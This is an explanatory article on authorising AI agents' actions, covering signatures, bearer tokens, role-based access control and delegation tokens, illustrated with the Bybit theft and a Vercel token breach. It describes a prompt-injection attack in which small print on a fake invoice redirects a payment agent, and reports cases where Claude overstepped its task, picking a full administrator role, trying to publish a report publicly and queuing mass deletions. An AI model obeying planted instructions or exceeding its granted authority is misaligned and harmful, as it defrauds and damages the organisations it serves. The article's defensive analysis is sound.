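# Authorising the actions of AI agents by role, policy and past behaviour as well as by cryptographic key

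## What a signature proves and what authorisation requires

In computing, authorisation is the decision whether to allow a request. Organisations have made such decisions about employees and ordinary programs for decades. For example, a payroll clerk may open salary records, and a backup program may copy files but not delete them. AI agents make the decision harder. An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions for a person or organisation, called its principal. The principal usually sets a goal, such as paying a supplier's invoices, and the agent works out the steps as it goes. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that different ways of achieving the same goal can involve access to different data and services, so permission for one does not necessarily cover another.

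An agent gets access to other systems with a credential, which is a key, token or certificate that those systems accept as proof of who is calling or of what the caller may do. It is a mistake to treat a valid signature on a payment as evidence that the company wanted to pay.

### Keys, signatures and tokens

A digital signature needs two matching keys, which are essentially very large numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. Suppose an agent in an accounts department sends its bank the message "pay €8,000 to account 4471". The agent's software first runs the message through a hash function, a calculation that turns text of any length into a short digest. Nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same digest. The software then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature. The bank receives the message and signature,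 calculates the digest itself, and uses the public key to check that the signature fits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approves three methods of this general kind for federal agencies in its *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023).

One of them, RSA, is simple enough to work through by hand. The public key is a pair of numbers (n, e) and the private key is (n, d). To sign a digest h, the software computes s = h^d mod n, the remainder after dividing h^d by n. The verifier computes s^e mod n, which should equal h. With toy values n = 33, e = 3, d = 7 and h = 2, the signature is 2^7 mod 33 = 29, and 29^3 mod 33 = 2, so the check passes. If someone alters the message and its digest becomes 5, the signature 29 still yields 2, so the check fails. Real keys run to hundreds of digits, real schemes pad the digest first, and the security depends on d being hard to work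 out from n and e. NIST does not expect the methods in this standard to withstand a large quantum computer, and has since issued others meant to do so. The gaps in what a signature proves would remain even if the mathematics were unbreakable.

When the check passes, the bank knows that a person or program with the private key signed exactly this message. This depends on the bank having the right public key. NIST's standard separates verification, the mathematical check, from validation, which also covers whether the claimed signer owns the key pair. Without assurance of ownership, according to the standard, anyone with a working key pair could sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. The usual remedy is a certificate, in which a trusted body called a certification authority signs a statement that a given public key belongs to a given owner.

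A certificate establishes little more than a name. In *Ten Risks of PKI*, a critique of the public key infrastructure that issues certificates, Ellison and Schneier (2000) warned that a certificate authority may protect its own keys well and still give no reason to rely on its certificates for a million-dollar purchase order. They asked who had given the authority the power to grant such authorisations.

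Many agents never sign anything. Instead, they present a bearer token, a string of characters that a server issued earlier. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) describes how these tokens work in OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one program act on a user's account in another. Any party that has the token can use it without showing that it holds a cryptographic key, so a token copied from a log file works as well as the original. Static API keys, the long-lived secrets that programs use to call one another's services, have the same weakness.

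Some newer tokens also require the caller to prove control of a private key, which makes a stolen token much less useful. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, notes that this proof does not show that a language model picked the tool for an authorised purpose.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature does not prove who used the key, because it verifies equally well whether the owner, a colleague or a thief made it. NIST's guidelines on authentication are meant to protect against stolen credentials but not against owners who share them willingly, because very few technical controls can detect such sharing. If an outside party generated the key pair, that party has also had the private key, and the owner has to trust it not to sign in the owner's name. There are more ways for a key to be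 misused when an agent uses it. Surapani and colleagues observe that a service receiving a static API key cannot distinguish a call by the intended agent from one made by compromised software, or from one that an attacker induced by planting instructions in something the agent read.

A genuine owner may also sign without understanding the message. In *Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures*, Schneier (2000) wrote that he had signed thousands of electronic documents, but his computer had always done the arithmetic. The mathematics, he wrote, "cannot bridge the gap between me and my computer". An agent widens that gap, since a language model now composes the message as well. Security standards include a safeguard called "authentication intent", which NIST's *Glossary* defines as confirming that a person means to authenticate, for instance by making them press a button, but pressing it is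 no evidence that they had read the payment that followed.

A signature also does not prove that the principal wanted the action. In security engineering, non-repudiation is the property that stops a party from credibly denying what it did, and Surapani and colleagues divide it into two kinds. Key-holder non-repudiation proves that the holder of a private key produced a signature, and it is reliably achievable. Intent non-repudiation would prove that a human understood and intended the specific effect. They regard this as an open problem because the agent's probabilistic reasoning, from the task a person approved to the call it made, leaves no cryptographic record. They think more cryptography will not solve this, and propose either asking a person to confirm consequential actions or proving formally that an action falls within the original instruction. The formal proof looks hard when the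 instruction is a sentence of ordinary English.

Signatures do not protect against replay, so a bank that receives the same signed message twice will verify it twice. Designers add a nonce, a value that never repeats, so that the bank can reject the second copy. But a new message can still rely on authority that is out of date. Bucci, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, an editor's draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, argues that delegated authority tends to fail when it is used rather than when it is issued. The credential is still valid and passes the check, but the purpose that justified the delegation has ended. In Bucci's example, refreshing a token overnight does not renew the task that somebody set up the previous morning.

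A payment can carry an authentic credential without current authority even when no AI is involved. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) lists several ordinary ways this happens. A finance director holds a delegation that the company has since amended. A supplier's account details change after someone approved the invoice. Two simultaneous requests are checked against the same remaining balance and together exceed a limit that neither exceeds alone. The paper comes from the company whose product it describes, so its claims for the remedy need some discounting, but the examples are easy to check with any accounts department.

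*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, appears to treat a signature as proof of authorisation. It proposes a kind of entity called an A-corp, which would act through AI agents and sign everything it does. If an A-corp started a wire transfer, outside observers could verify that it was authorised by checking the signature, without having to settle whether "the same" AI persists from one moment to the next. This makes sense as a rule for attribution, because the law could hold whoever controls the master key answerable for whatever it signs. But the paper also describes investigators tracing signatures after they discover unauthorised access, so an act that nobody permitted can still carry a signature. Signatures in this scheme therefore help a court find a responsible party, but they don't help a company decide whether to release a payment.

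### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication means establishing who or what is making a request, while authorisation means deciding whether to allow this request from this principal now. People often confuse the two, partly because one credential can serve both purposes. A token can identify the caller and also list what the caller may do, usually in terms as broad as "send email", without specifying which email, to whom or for what task.

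Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, state the difference as a pair of non-implications, where the struck arrow means "does not imply":

AuthN(agent) ⇏ AuthZ(agent, action, resource, context, policy)

Delegate(user, agent, capability) ⇏ AuthZ(request)

The first line covers an agent that has proved its identity, and the second an agent to which a user has handed some power. Either fact may be necessary. Neither is enough, because the answer can still turn on the target, the circumstances, the version of the policy in force and the time. For an agent that acts on someone's behalf, it helps to name the principal separately and to write authorisation as a function:

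decision = policy(principal, agent, action, resource, context, time)

For the message to the bank, the principal might be a particular clerk, and the agent might be the accounts software acting for that clerk. The action is paying €8,000 to account 4471, and the resource is the company's own bank account. The context includes the invoice, the machine the request came from, how much the agent has already paid, and whether the payee's details changed recently. The possible decisions are to allow the payment, refuse it or send it to someone for approval.

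The industry's standard format is close to this. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) defines how one component requests a decision from another. Each request has four parts: subject, action, resource and context (which includes the time). The response is true or false, and errors in evaluating a request default to false. If stronger authentication is needed, the response is false with an explanation attached, and an organisation could signal a need for human approval the same way.

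The format has a single subject field, which is awkward for agents because one agent may work for two clerks with different powers. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, describes existing "on-behalf-of" tokens that identify the user and the agent in separate entries, so the receiving service can read both.

An authorisation decision also needs an enforcement point, the component that lets a request through or stops it. As Bucci puts it, authorisation without enforcement is advisory. The language model should not make or enforce these decisions. Surapani and colleagues treat a model's choice to call a tool as a proposal that the surrounding system must still check.

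### Role, policy, grant, approval and baseline

To make the decision, an organisation draws on five things, four of which can confer or limit authority.

A role is a named set of permissions for a job, such as "accounts-payable agent", that the organisation assigns to people or software. It covers what the holder may generally do and lasts until someone changes it. Policy is the machine-readable rules that determine which actions are allowed, which are refused and which need approval.

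A grant gives an agent authority for one task, with limits on actions, amounts, recipients and time. Zhou and Zhang describe it as part of the user's authority, passed on under stated conditions and always within the organisation's policy. Windley argues in *Why Authorization Is the Hard Problem in Agentic AI* (2026) that the standing authority of a role works for people because their employers trust them to exercise judgement, but that an agent given only a role and a token gets more authority than its principal meant to delegate.

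An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that lets a sensitive action proceed or widens a grant.

A behavioural baseline is a record or model of what an agent, user or account normally does. A monitor compares new actions against it, for instance by the order of calls, the amounts or the resources involved. A policy can take the result into account as evidence, but the result alone doesn't grant permission or prove that it was missing.

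### A running example

An accounts-payable agent works for a clerk in a company's finance department. Four limits apply to the payments it makes.

| Where the limit comes from | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The clerk's own authority | Payments of up to €25,000 |
| The agent's role | €10,000 per payment |
| The agent's grant | One supplier's approved invoices, €20,000 in total, until Friday |
| Company policy on changed accounts | If the payee's account changed in the last 30 days, payment only with approval from someone other than the clerk |

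The role caps each payment, while the grant caps the total of all payments made under it, so anyone checking the grant needs a running total. The clerk's €25,000 limit is the most the clerk could delegate to the agent. The rule on changed accounts applies separation of duties, the principle that no single person or agent may complete a sensitive process alone.

Suppose the company's payment system receives the requests below. The four lettered cases are independent of one another. All the requests arrive before Friday and cite approved invoices from the right supplier. Every message was signed with the agent's private key and arrived unaltered, and the agent's certificate is current, so signature verification gives the same result in all four cases.

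- **A.** €8,000 to the supplier's usual account.
- **B.** €8,000 to the supplier's account, the details of which changed yesterday.
- **C.** Three payments of €9,500 each in one morning, to the usual account.
- **D.** €8,000 to the usual account, sent at 03:00 from a machine that the company has never seen before.

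## How correctly signed requests turn out to be unauthorised

The signatures verify in all four cases, but only request A is clearly within the agent's authority. Request B needs approval from someone other than the clerk, and nobody has given it. Request C exceeds the grant's €20,000 limit at the third payment, which brings the total to €28,500. Request D satisfies every written limit, but it came at an odd hour from an unknown machine. This may mean that a thief has the key, or only that somebody moved the agent to a new server.

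Correctly signed requests have turned out to be unauthorised in several recurring ways. Someone may sign a message without knowing what it does, or an attacker may use a stolen or leaked credential. An agent may follow instructions that an outsider planted in a document, or use access its principal gave it to do more than the principal intended. Authority may also end while the credential still works. A check that stops one of these failures may not stop another. For example, a device that guards a private key doesn't help if someone tricks the key's owner into signing.

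### The signer was deceived

On 21 February 2025 thieves emptied a wallet belonging to Bybit, a Dubai-based cryptocurrency exchange. They took $1.46 billion, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, and news reports called it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever.

The money was in a cold wallet, one that its owner keeps offline. Bybit managed it through Safe{Wallet}, a widely used service that releases funds only after several people have signed, three in Bybit's case. The wallet was a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (here Ethereum) and moves the funds it holds. The program checked the signatures and then carried out whatever instructions the signed message contained.

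Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed the theft from the altered website code and the public blockchain record. The earliest steps come from an investigation by Safe and the security company Mandiant, which The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) covers. Together they give this sequence:

1. On 4 February a developer at Safe downloaded a software project, probably after an approach by the attackers, who then took over the developer's laptop.
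2. The attackers hijacked the developer's open sessions with Amazon's cloud service. This got them past multi-factor authentication, and they kept to the developer's usual schedule to avoid notice.
3. They added malicious code to the Safe website, where it stayed from 19 to 21 February. The site worked normally for other customers.
4. Bybit staff set up a routine transfer from the cold wallet to a hot wallet, one connected to the internet. When a signer went to sign, the malicious code saved a copy of the transfer, swapped in different contents and sent those to the signer's wallet for signature.
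5. Once the signer had approved, the code put the original details back but kept the signature on the swapped contents. The other signers therefore probably saw the transfer they expected.
6. With three signatures in hand, the attackers submitted the swapped transaction to the blockchain themselves. The wallet checked the signatures, which were correct, and ran it.

The swapped transaction changed the wallet's own program and sent no money. A Safe wallet consists of a small contract that holds the funds and a second contract that contains the operating rules, whose address is stored in the first. The attackers used an instruction called delegatecall, which makes one contract run another's code as its own and lets that code overwrite the first contract's stored data. Their code contained a function named "transfer", like an ordinary token payment, and the amount was zero, but the function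 replaced the stored address with that of a contract the attackers had written. The wallet then ran on the attackers' rules, and they took everything in it, including 401,347 ether, Ethereum's currency.

Nobody outside Bybit knows exactly what the signers saw. Rivas and colleagues infer that the website showed the intended transfer, and that the signers' hardware wallets (small devices that hold private keys) showed either the raw contents of the real message or nothing useful. A signer who saw the raw contents would have had to notice that a field called "operation" was 1 (delegatecall) instead of 0, next to a long string of unreadable characters. Even a signer who noticed might not have been suspicious, because Bybit had made a legitimate delegatecall transaction on 14 January. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company that worked on the case, told Communications of the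 ACM that the signers approved without verifying the full details on the device. That is probably true, but the details would have been hard to check.

Early accounts of the theft were wrong about where the attackers got in. On the day it happened, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) reported that they appeared to have compromised several signers' devices. Five days later, an interim report by the security firm Sygnia, described in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), pointed to the Safe developer's machine. Bybit (2025) then announced that two outside firms had found no sign of a break-in to its own systems. Bybit had an interest in that finding, but Safe confirmed, against its own interest, that the attackers had got in through Safe's systems. More secure computers at Bybit would therefore not have prevented the theft, and requiring three signatures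 gave little extra protection because all three signers relied on the same website.

A simple check of the signature against the proposal's contents could have exposed the swap. The signature matched the swapped transaction but not the transfer that the code had put back, and Safe's server apparently accepted the mismatched pair. Rivas and colleagues found that the server now rejects a proposal whose signature does not match its contents. This blocks one version of the attack, but attackers who control a website can instead change what it displays.

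Rivas and colleagues also suggest that an internal service checking transactions against set policies might have prevented the theft. Bybit's cold wallet normally sent ether to its hot wallet, so a rule allowing only those transfers would have blocked the swapped transaction, however many people had signed it. Anyone who had the three signatures could submit the transaction, so Bybit would have had to run such a check before the signers released them. Alternatively, the wallet's own program could enforce the rule. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recommends disabling delegatecall there, which would have stopped this attack, though Bybit would then have needed another way to make transactions like the one in January. It also recommends that signers recompute the transaction's digest on a separate, secure computer and compare it with the one on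 the hardware wallet. *The Bybit Incident* (Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu, 2025) likewise called for validating each transaction through several independent channels.

An attacker can also swap a request without deceiving a person. Bucci describes a deployed system that signed a set of permissions and the request made under them as two separate documents. An attacker attached a different request to a valid set of permissions, and both signatures still verified. The designers fixed the flaw by using a single signature to cover both documents.

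### The credential was stolen

In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, disclosed that an intruder had got into some of its internal systems through Context.ai, an AI tool that one of its employees used. The tool had an OAuth token that let it act on the employee's behalf in their Google work account. According to a timeline by the security company Trend Micro, the attacker obtained that token and began using it in March.

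According to Vercel's security bulletin (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker reached an internal Vercel environment, then listed and decrypted customers' environment variables. These are settings that an application reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys for other services. Customers can mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading its value later. The attacker got variables that customers had not marked as sensitive.

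This made the theft spread. Vercel told customers to treat any API keys, database credentials and signing keys among those variables as potentially exposed. A thief with a customer's signing key can sign anything in the customer's name. It is unclear how much of this happened. Trend Micro cites one customer's report that OpenAI warned of a leaked API key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel published its bulletin. It treats claims that someone was selling Vercel's data as unverified. Vercel refers to a "limited subset" of customers and a small number of further accounts, without giving figures. It closed the incident on 16 October.

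Nobody at Vercel approved anything on the day of the attack, unlike Bybit's signers. The employee had already given Context.ai access, and the attacker used it. Google could not have distinguished the attacker from Context.ai by the bearer token alone. Multi-factor authentication also gives little protection here, because the service issues the token after the user has logged in. The Bybit attackers bypassed it in the same way when they hijacked the Safe developer's cloud sessions.

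Tying the token to a private key would help, unless the thief has broken into the tool that holds the key. Giving the token narrower access would limit the damage. An organisation can also decide which outside tools its employees may connect to their work accounts. Vercel advised administrators at other organisations to check for Context.ai's app immediately, because the compromise may have affected hundreds of the app's users across many organisations.

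The other hope is to detect the thief during the attack. Vercel found some of the additional affected accounts by searching its logs of network requests and variable reads, so the intrusion left at least some traces. The Hacker News reports that the intruders at Safe matched the developer's schedule, but that they connected through a commercial service that hides a user's location and their software identified itself as Kali Linux, a security-testing operating system. A monitor might have caught them by checking the machine, as in request D, but not by checking working hours alone.

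### The agent was steered by text it read

Norm Hardy described an early version of this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His story came from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, though he said he had changed some details. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write files there. The same directory contained the company's billing records.

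Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system allowed it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy's "confused deputy" is a program that holds authority from two parties and cannot keep track of which authority it is using for which purpose. In Hardy's example, a user asked a compiler to write to a file that the user had no right to touch. The compiler had permission to write there only so that it could keep its statistics, but it used that permission to serve the user's request. The operating system correctly checked that the compiler could write to the file, but did not check on whose behalf it was writing. One way to avoid the problem is to make users hand over their own permission along with the file's name.

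AI agents are in a similar position. Suppose a fraudster sends the accounts-payable agent an invoice that looks like the supplier's, with an instruction in small print for any automated system to use a new bank account. The agent then sends a request to pay the new account, signed with its own key. It is using the authority the clerk gave it to follow the fraudster's instruction about where to pay. Security researchers call this kind of planted instruction prompt injection. Bucci calls the result "confused deputy 2.0" and points out that the crafted text can redirect the agent without breaking any access rule.

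The newer version is harder to fix. Hardy's user could only supply a file name where the compiler expected one, and the compiler still ran as its programmers had written it. A language model receives both the clerk's instructions and the supplier's invoice as text, and any sentence in either can affect what it does next. Asking the model whose instruction it is following is not a reliable check, because the same text may have affected its answer.

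How often these attacks succeed depends heavily on the model and the system around it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some of the best recent figures. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. In auto mode, a separate classifier reviews each action before it runs, so the user does not have to approve every one. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test it in July 2026, along with OpenAI's competing agent, Codex. The testers ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have led to irreversible harm such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

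| Agent and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with auto mode | 0% |
| Recent Claude models, without additional safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with its Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with full access | 19.03% |

The Claude models rarely failed even without the classifier, so most of the resistance evidently came from the models themselves. For GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewing each action reduced successful attacks by about two-thirds. Anthropic paid for the test and had a product to promote, and OpenAI updated its reviewer soon afterwards, so the comparison between companies may not hold for long. Ten runs of one scenario also provide less evidence than ten different scenarios would. Even no successful attacks in 72 scenarios is compatible with a failure rate of a few per cent on new ones, which would be too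 high for an agent that reads thousands of invoices.

A fixed rule can help when the model fails. In the invoice example, the company's policy on recently changed accounts would refer the payment to a second person, as it does in request B, even if the small print misled the model. The policy would not help if the fraudster asked for something it allows, such as paying a false invoice to an account that has been on file for months.

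### The agent went beyond its task

An agent can also exceed its authority when nobody has attacked it. Anthropic reports an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access, which would let a person view the company's cloud spending but not change anything. Claude instead chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. Auto mode's classifier blocked the action before it took effect because the role went far beyond the request.

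Anthropic's two-sentence account does not explain why Claude chose that role. One possible reason is that an administrator can see the bills, and an agent that considers only whether it has completed the task has little reason to look for a narrower role. Claude presumably also had permission to assign the role, since otherwise the cloud service would have refused and the classifier would have had nothing to prevent.

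Anthropic gives two more examples of actions that the classifier stopped. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The user wanted the report shared, but would not have accepted this way of sharing it. In another long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which cloud software runs, and queued deletions that would have wiped out training jobs on hundreds of processors.

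Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In auto mode, 2.4% of these sessions contained a serious harmful action, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly asked for. The figure was 6.3% for flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand. The rate across all sessions is probably much lower, because the flagged sessions already looked suspicious.

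Several small permissions can also add up to a large one. Bucci warns that a delegate may combine grants to do something that none of them was meant to allow. For example, an accounts agent might have one grant to update suppliers' bank details and another to pay suppliers. Each is reasonable alone, but together they let the agent redirect a payment with no one else involved. Request C is a simpler case, in which small payments add up.

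The most reliable remedy for the billing case would have been a grant that let Claude assign only the billing role. The cloud service would then have refused the administrator role without anyone judging what the user meant. But somebody has to write that grant in advance, and much of the appeal of an agent is that it can take on tasks nobody has planned in detail. A reviewing model is more flexible but less reliable. When the AI safety company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's classifier with synthetic attacks, the classifier still missed 7% of them after improvements, although those attacks were much more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes.

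Narrow grants also do little against an agent that bypasses its limits. Bucci notes that language-model agents have found and exploited system flaws to act beyond what their principals had delegated. The organisation is then dealing with a break-in rather than the use of valid access.

### The authority had lapsed or its purpose had ended

Suppose the clerk gives the accounts-payable agent its grant on Monday, and the grant runs until Friday. On Wednesday the company falls out with the supplier and decides to stop paying it. On Thursday the agent, following its instructions, pays the supplier €8,000 against an invoice that someone approved on Monday. The token has not expired, and the payment is within the role's cap and the grant's total, but the company had already decided not to pay.

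Bucci calls this "ghost execution". It can happen in two ways. In one, nobody tells the payment system about the decision to stop the payments, perhaps because the manager who made it does not know that an agent is making them. Bucci argues that enforcement points usually have no record of whether the task behind a credential is still active, so they have nothing to check.

In the other, someone does cancel the grant, but the cancellation reaches the server too late. Many tokens contain their own expiry date, and a server can check the date and the issuer's signature without contacting the issuer. This is fast and works even if the issuer is offline, but the server will accept the token until it expires on Friday, even if someone cancelled the grant on Wednesday. The server could query the issuer before every payment, but a small gap would remain, because a payment and a cancellation sent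 at almost the same moment may arrive in either order.

The server also needs a rule for when it asks and gets no answer. According to Bucci, most systems allow the request anyway. Bucci thinks they should refuse it unless someone has deliberately decided otherwise, for example to give doctors access in an emergency. Refusal seems right for supplier payments, since a late payment is usually easier to fix than a wrong one.

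An early expiry date reduces the damage but does not solve the problem. Bucci's principle is that a grant should end when the reason for it ends, and a date is only a guess at when that will be. Sometimes the person who gave the authority cannot withdraw it. Someone might set up an agent to pay household bills and later fall seriously ill, or slowly lose the ability to manage money, and there may be no single event that would prompt a system to check. Bucci wants systems to track whether the person behind a delegation can still direct or stop it, and says that current standards do not specify this. This would be difficult without intrusive monitoring of that person.

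Credentials often remain valid after the work they were issued for has ended. After its breach, Vercel warned customers that deleting a project, or even an account, would not protect them. Credentials stored in the project, such as a database password, could still give access to the customer's live systems until someone replaced them.

### When the mathematics weakens

The cryptography worked in all of these cases, but it may not always. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's newer, post-quantum standards. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether any signature method is among them. Both companies plan to move their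 own systems to the newer standards by the middle of 2027. On 2 December the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to speed up the same change (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

If someone learned to forge signatures, a valid signature would no longer show even that the owner's key had been used. Limits on amounts and payees would still apply to a forged request, unless the attacker could also forge changes to those limits.

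### Checks that could have caught each failure

Nobody has rerun these incidents with different controls in place, so the table rests partly on inference.

| What went wrong | Checks that could have caught it | How the failure could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The signer was deceived (Bybit) | Comparing the transaction on a separate computer; a rule in the wallet that allows only ordinary transfers to known accounts | Signers skip the comparison, or the company relaxes the rule for an unusual transaction |
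| Someone stole the credential (Vercel and Context.ai) | Tokens tied to a private key; narrow access for outside tools; alerts about unfamiliar machines | The thief controls the tool that holds the key, or imitates normal use |
| Planted text steered the agent (the false invoice) | A second person's approval for recently changed accounts; screening of what the agent reads; review of each action | The text asks for something the policy allows, or the approver believes it too |
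| The agent went beyond its task (the billing-access case) | A grant limited to the exact role or amount; a running total; review of each action against the request | Nobody foresaw the task, so the grant is too broad, and the reviewer misses the action |
| The authority had lapsed or its purpose had ended (the cancelled supplier) | Checking the current state of the grant and the task before each action; early expiry | Nobody recorded that the task was over, or the payment arrives just before the cancellation |
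| Someone forged the signature (no case in the joint statement) | Moving to post-quantum signatures; limits on amounts and payees | The forged request stays within the limits |

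## Giving the agent an identity and a role in the organisation

Most of the checks in that table work only if the payment system can identify which agent is calling, whom it is working for and what job the company has given it. Companies already keep this information about their employees, usually through role-based access control, so the easiest plan is to give agents roles too. This works well for limiting what an agent can reach, but is much less useful for predicting what it will do.

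### How role-based access control works

David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn proposed the method in *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992). Many systems at the time let a file's owner decide who else could use it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn objected that employees do not usually own the data they work with. The company or agency does, and it generally decides what people may do according to their jobs.

"Role-Based Access Controls" (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) defines a role as a set of transactions, where a transaction is a program together with the data it uses. A bank teller who records a deposit and a supervisor who corrects one may need to read and write the same files, but their roles allow them to run different programs.

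Ravi Sandhu and three colleagues turned the idea into a formal model in *Role-Based Access Control Models* (1996). The basic model has four parts:

- Users are people. The paper mentions that the term could extend to autonomous agents such as robots, but keeps to people for simplicity.
- Roles are job functions, such as accounts clerk.
- Permissions each approve one kind of access to one or more things, such as creating payments from the company's main account.
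- Sessions are periods of work in which one user switches on some or all of their roles.

Two relations connect the parts. User assignment (UA) is a list of pairs that match users to roles, and permission assignment (PA) is a list of pairs that match permissions to roles. A user can switch on only the roles that UA gives them. The permissions available in a session s are then

permissions(s) = {p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some role r that is active in s}

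A user has the combined permissions of all their active roles. A clerk who switches on only an invoice-reading role cannot pay anyone in that session, even if the clerk also has a payment role.

Organisations adopted roles largely because they save administrators work. If 50 clerks need the same 40 permissions, assigning each permission directly takes 2,000 entries. With a role, it takes 90, one for each clerk and one for each permission. When a clerk leaves, the administrator deletes one entry instead of 40. The 1996 model also supports separation of duties by letting administrators forbid one person from holding two conflicting roles.

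### Three ways to connect an agent

To use this model for an agent, a company has to decide which user the agent acts as. The agent may use an employee's login, share an account with other software, or have its own identity.

The quickest way to give the agent an identity is to let it borrow the clerk's. The clerk gives the agent their password, or runs it on a laptop where it can do whatever the clerk's account can do. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on public comments, reports that people commonly give agents both personal and work credentials. The agent's payments then go through under the clerk's name, so the payment system applies the clerk's €25,000 limit instead of the agent's €10,000 one, and the log names the clerk for every payment. If the clerk later disputes a payment, the company may be unable to show whether the clerk or the agent made it. To cut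 the agent off, somebody has to change the clerk's password and end the clerk's open sessions, which interrupts the clerk's work.

A service account belongs to a program instead of a person, and companies have used them for years for jobs such as nightly backups. When several programs share one, the account must have every permission that any of them needs, and its log entries do not show which program acted or for whom. Administrators may also hesitate to disable it, because that would stop all the other programs. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a purchasing agent that a team has put on an existing account with broad permissions to meet a deadline. Within two weeks, the agent has renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details, and the finance system has approved those changes automatically. A real team in a hurry could easily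 make the same choice.

The remaining option is to give the agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and to name a person accountable for it. NIST's post recommends treating agents this way, as "first-class entities", each tied to the user or system that operates it. The log can then record that the agent acted for the clerk, and an administrator can disable the agent without affecting anyone else.

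| How the agent connects | Permissions | Logs | Withdrawing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | Everything the employee may do | Name only the employee | Interrupts the employee's work |
| Shared service account | Everything any program on the account needs | Name only the account | Stops the other programs too |
| Own identity and named owner | Whatever the company assigns to this agent | Can name the agent and the user | Stops only this agent |

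A service account that only one agent uses, with narrow permissions and a named owner, is close to what the last row describes. It still needs a way to show which employee the agent is working for.

The agent's owner need not be the principal. The head of accounts payable might own the agent, review its role every few months and decide when to retire it, while different clerks use it. The agent's authority to make each payment should come from the clerk who requested that payment. If it came from the owner, any clerk could use the agent to spend up to the department head's limit.

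Owners also change jobs. Enterprise Security Tech reports that government cybersecurity guidance warns of "orphaned agents", which keep running with broad permissions when nobody is clearly responsible for them any more. The guidance calls for a register of all active agents. A register would help only if someone keeps it up to date, so it makes sense to connect it to the personnel system and automatically suspend any agent whose owner leaves without a replacement.

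It is less clear how long an agent's identity should last. Some agents run for months, while others do one task and stop within a minute. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether the details that identify an agent should be fixed or should change with each task. A reasonable compromise is to keep the agent's name and owner fixed but give each run its own short-lived credential and run number. SPIFFE, one framework the paper lists, issues cryptographic identities to running programs, and its companion software can check facts about a program before issuing one. Programs then don't need a permanent key in a configuration file, where people often leave keys unprotected, according to NIST's post.

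### A token that names both the user and the agent

An agent with its own identity still has to show whom it is working for. The standard method is OAuth token exchange, which the specification RFC 8693 has defined since 2020. For the accounts-payable agent it could work like this:

1. The clerk logs in and asks the agent to pay the supplier's invoices. The agent's software now has one token that represents the clerk and another that represents the agent.
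2. The software sends both to the company's authorisation server and asks for a token that the payment system will accept.
3. The server checks both tokens, and checks that this agent may act for this clerk.
4. The server issues a new, signed token that names them both, and the agent presents it with each payment request.

The contents of the new token might look like this (the notes on the right are not part of it):

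```
{
  "iss": "company-auth-server",      who issued the token
  "aud": "payment-system",           the only system that should accept it
  "sub": "clerk-117",                the user the agent is working for
  "act": { "sub": "ap-agent-03" },   the agent that is making the request
  "scope": "payments:create",        the kind of action it covers
  "grant": "G-2291",                 the company's record of the task
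  "exp": 1796810700                  when it expires
}
```

The "act" entry, short for actor, distinguishes this token from one that the clerk would use personally. RFC 8693 also permits tokens without it, in which case the agent impersonates the clerk and the payment system cannot tell them apart. *Delegated authorization* (Olivier, 2026) quotes the specification on the difference. An agent that impersonates the clerk gets all of the clerk's rights, whereas under delegation it keeps its own identity and everyone understands that it represents the clerk. A company that says it uses token exchange may therefore still be logging the agent's actions under the clerk's name.

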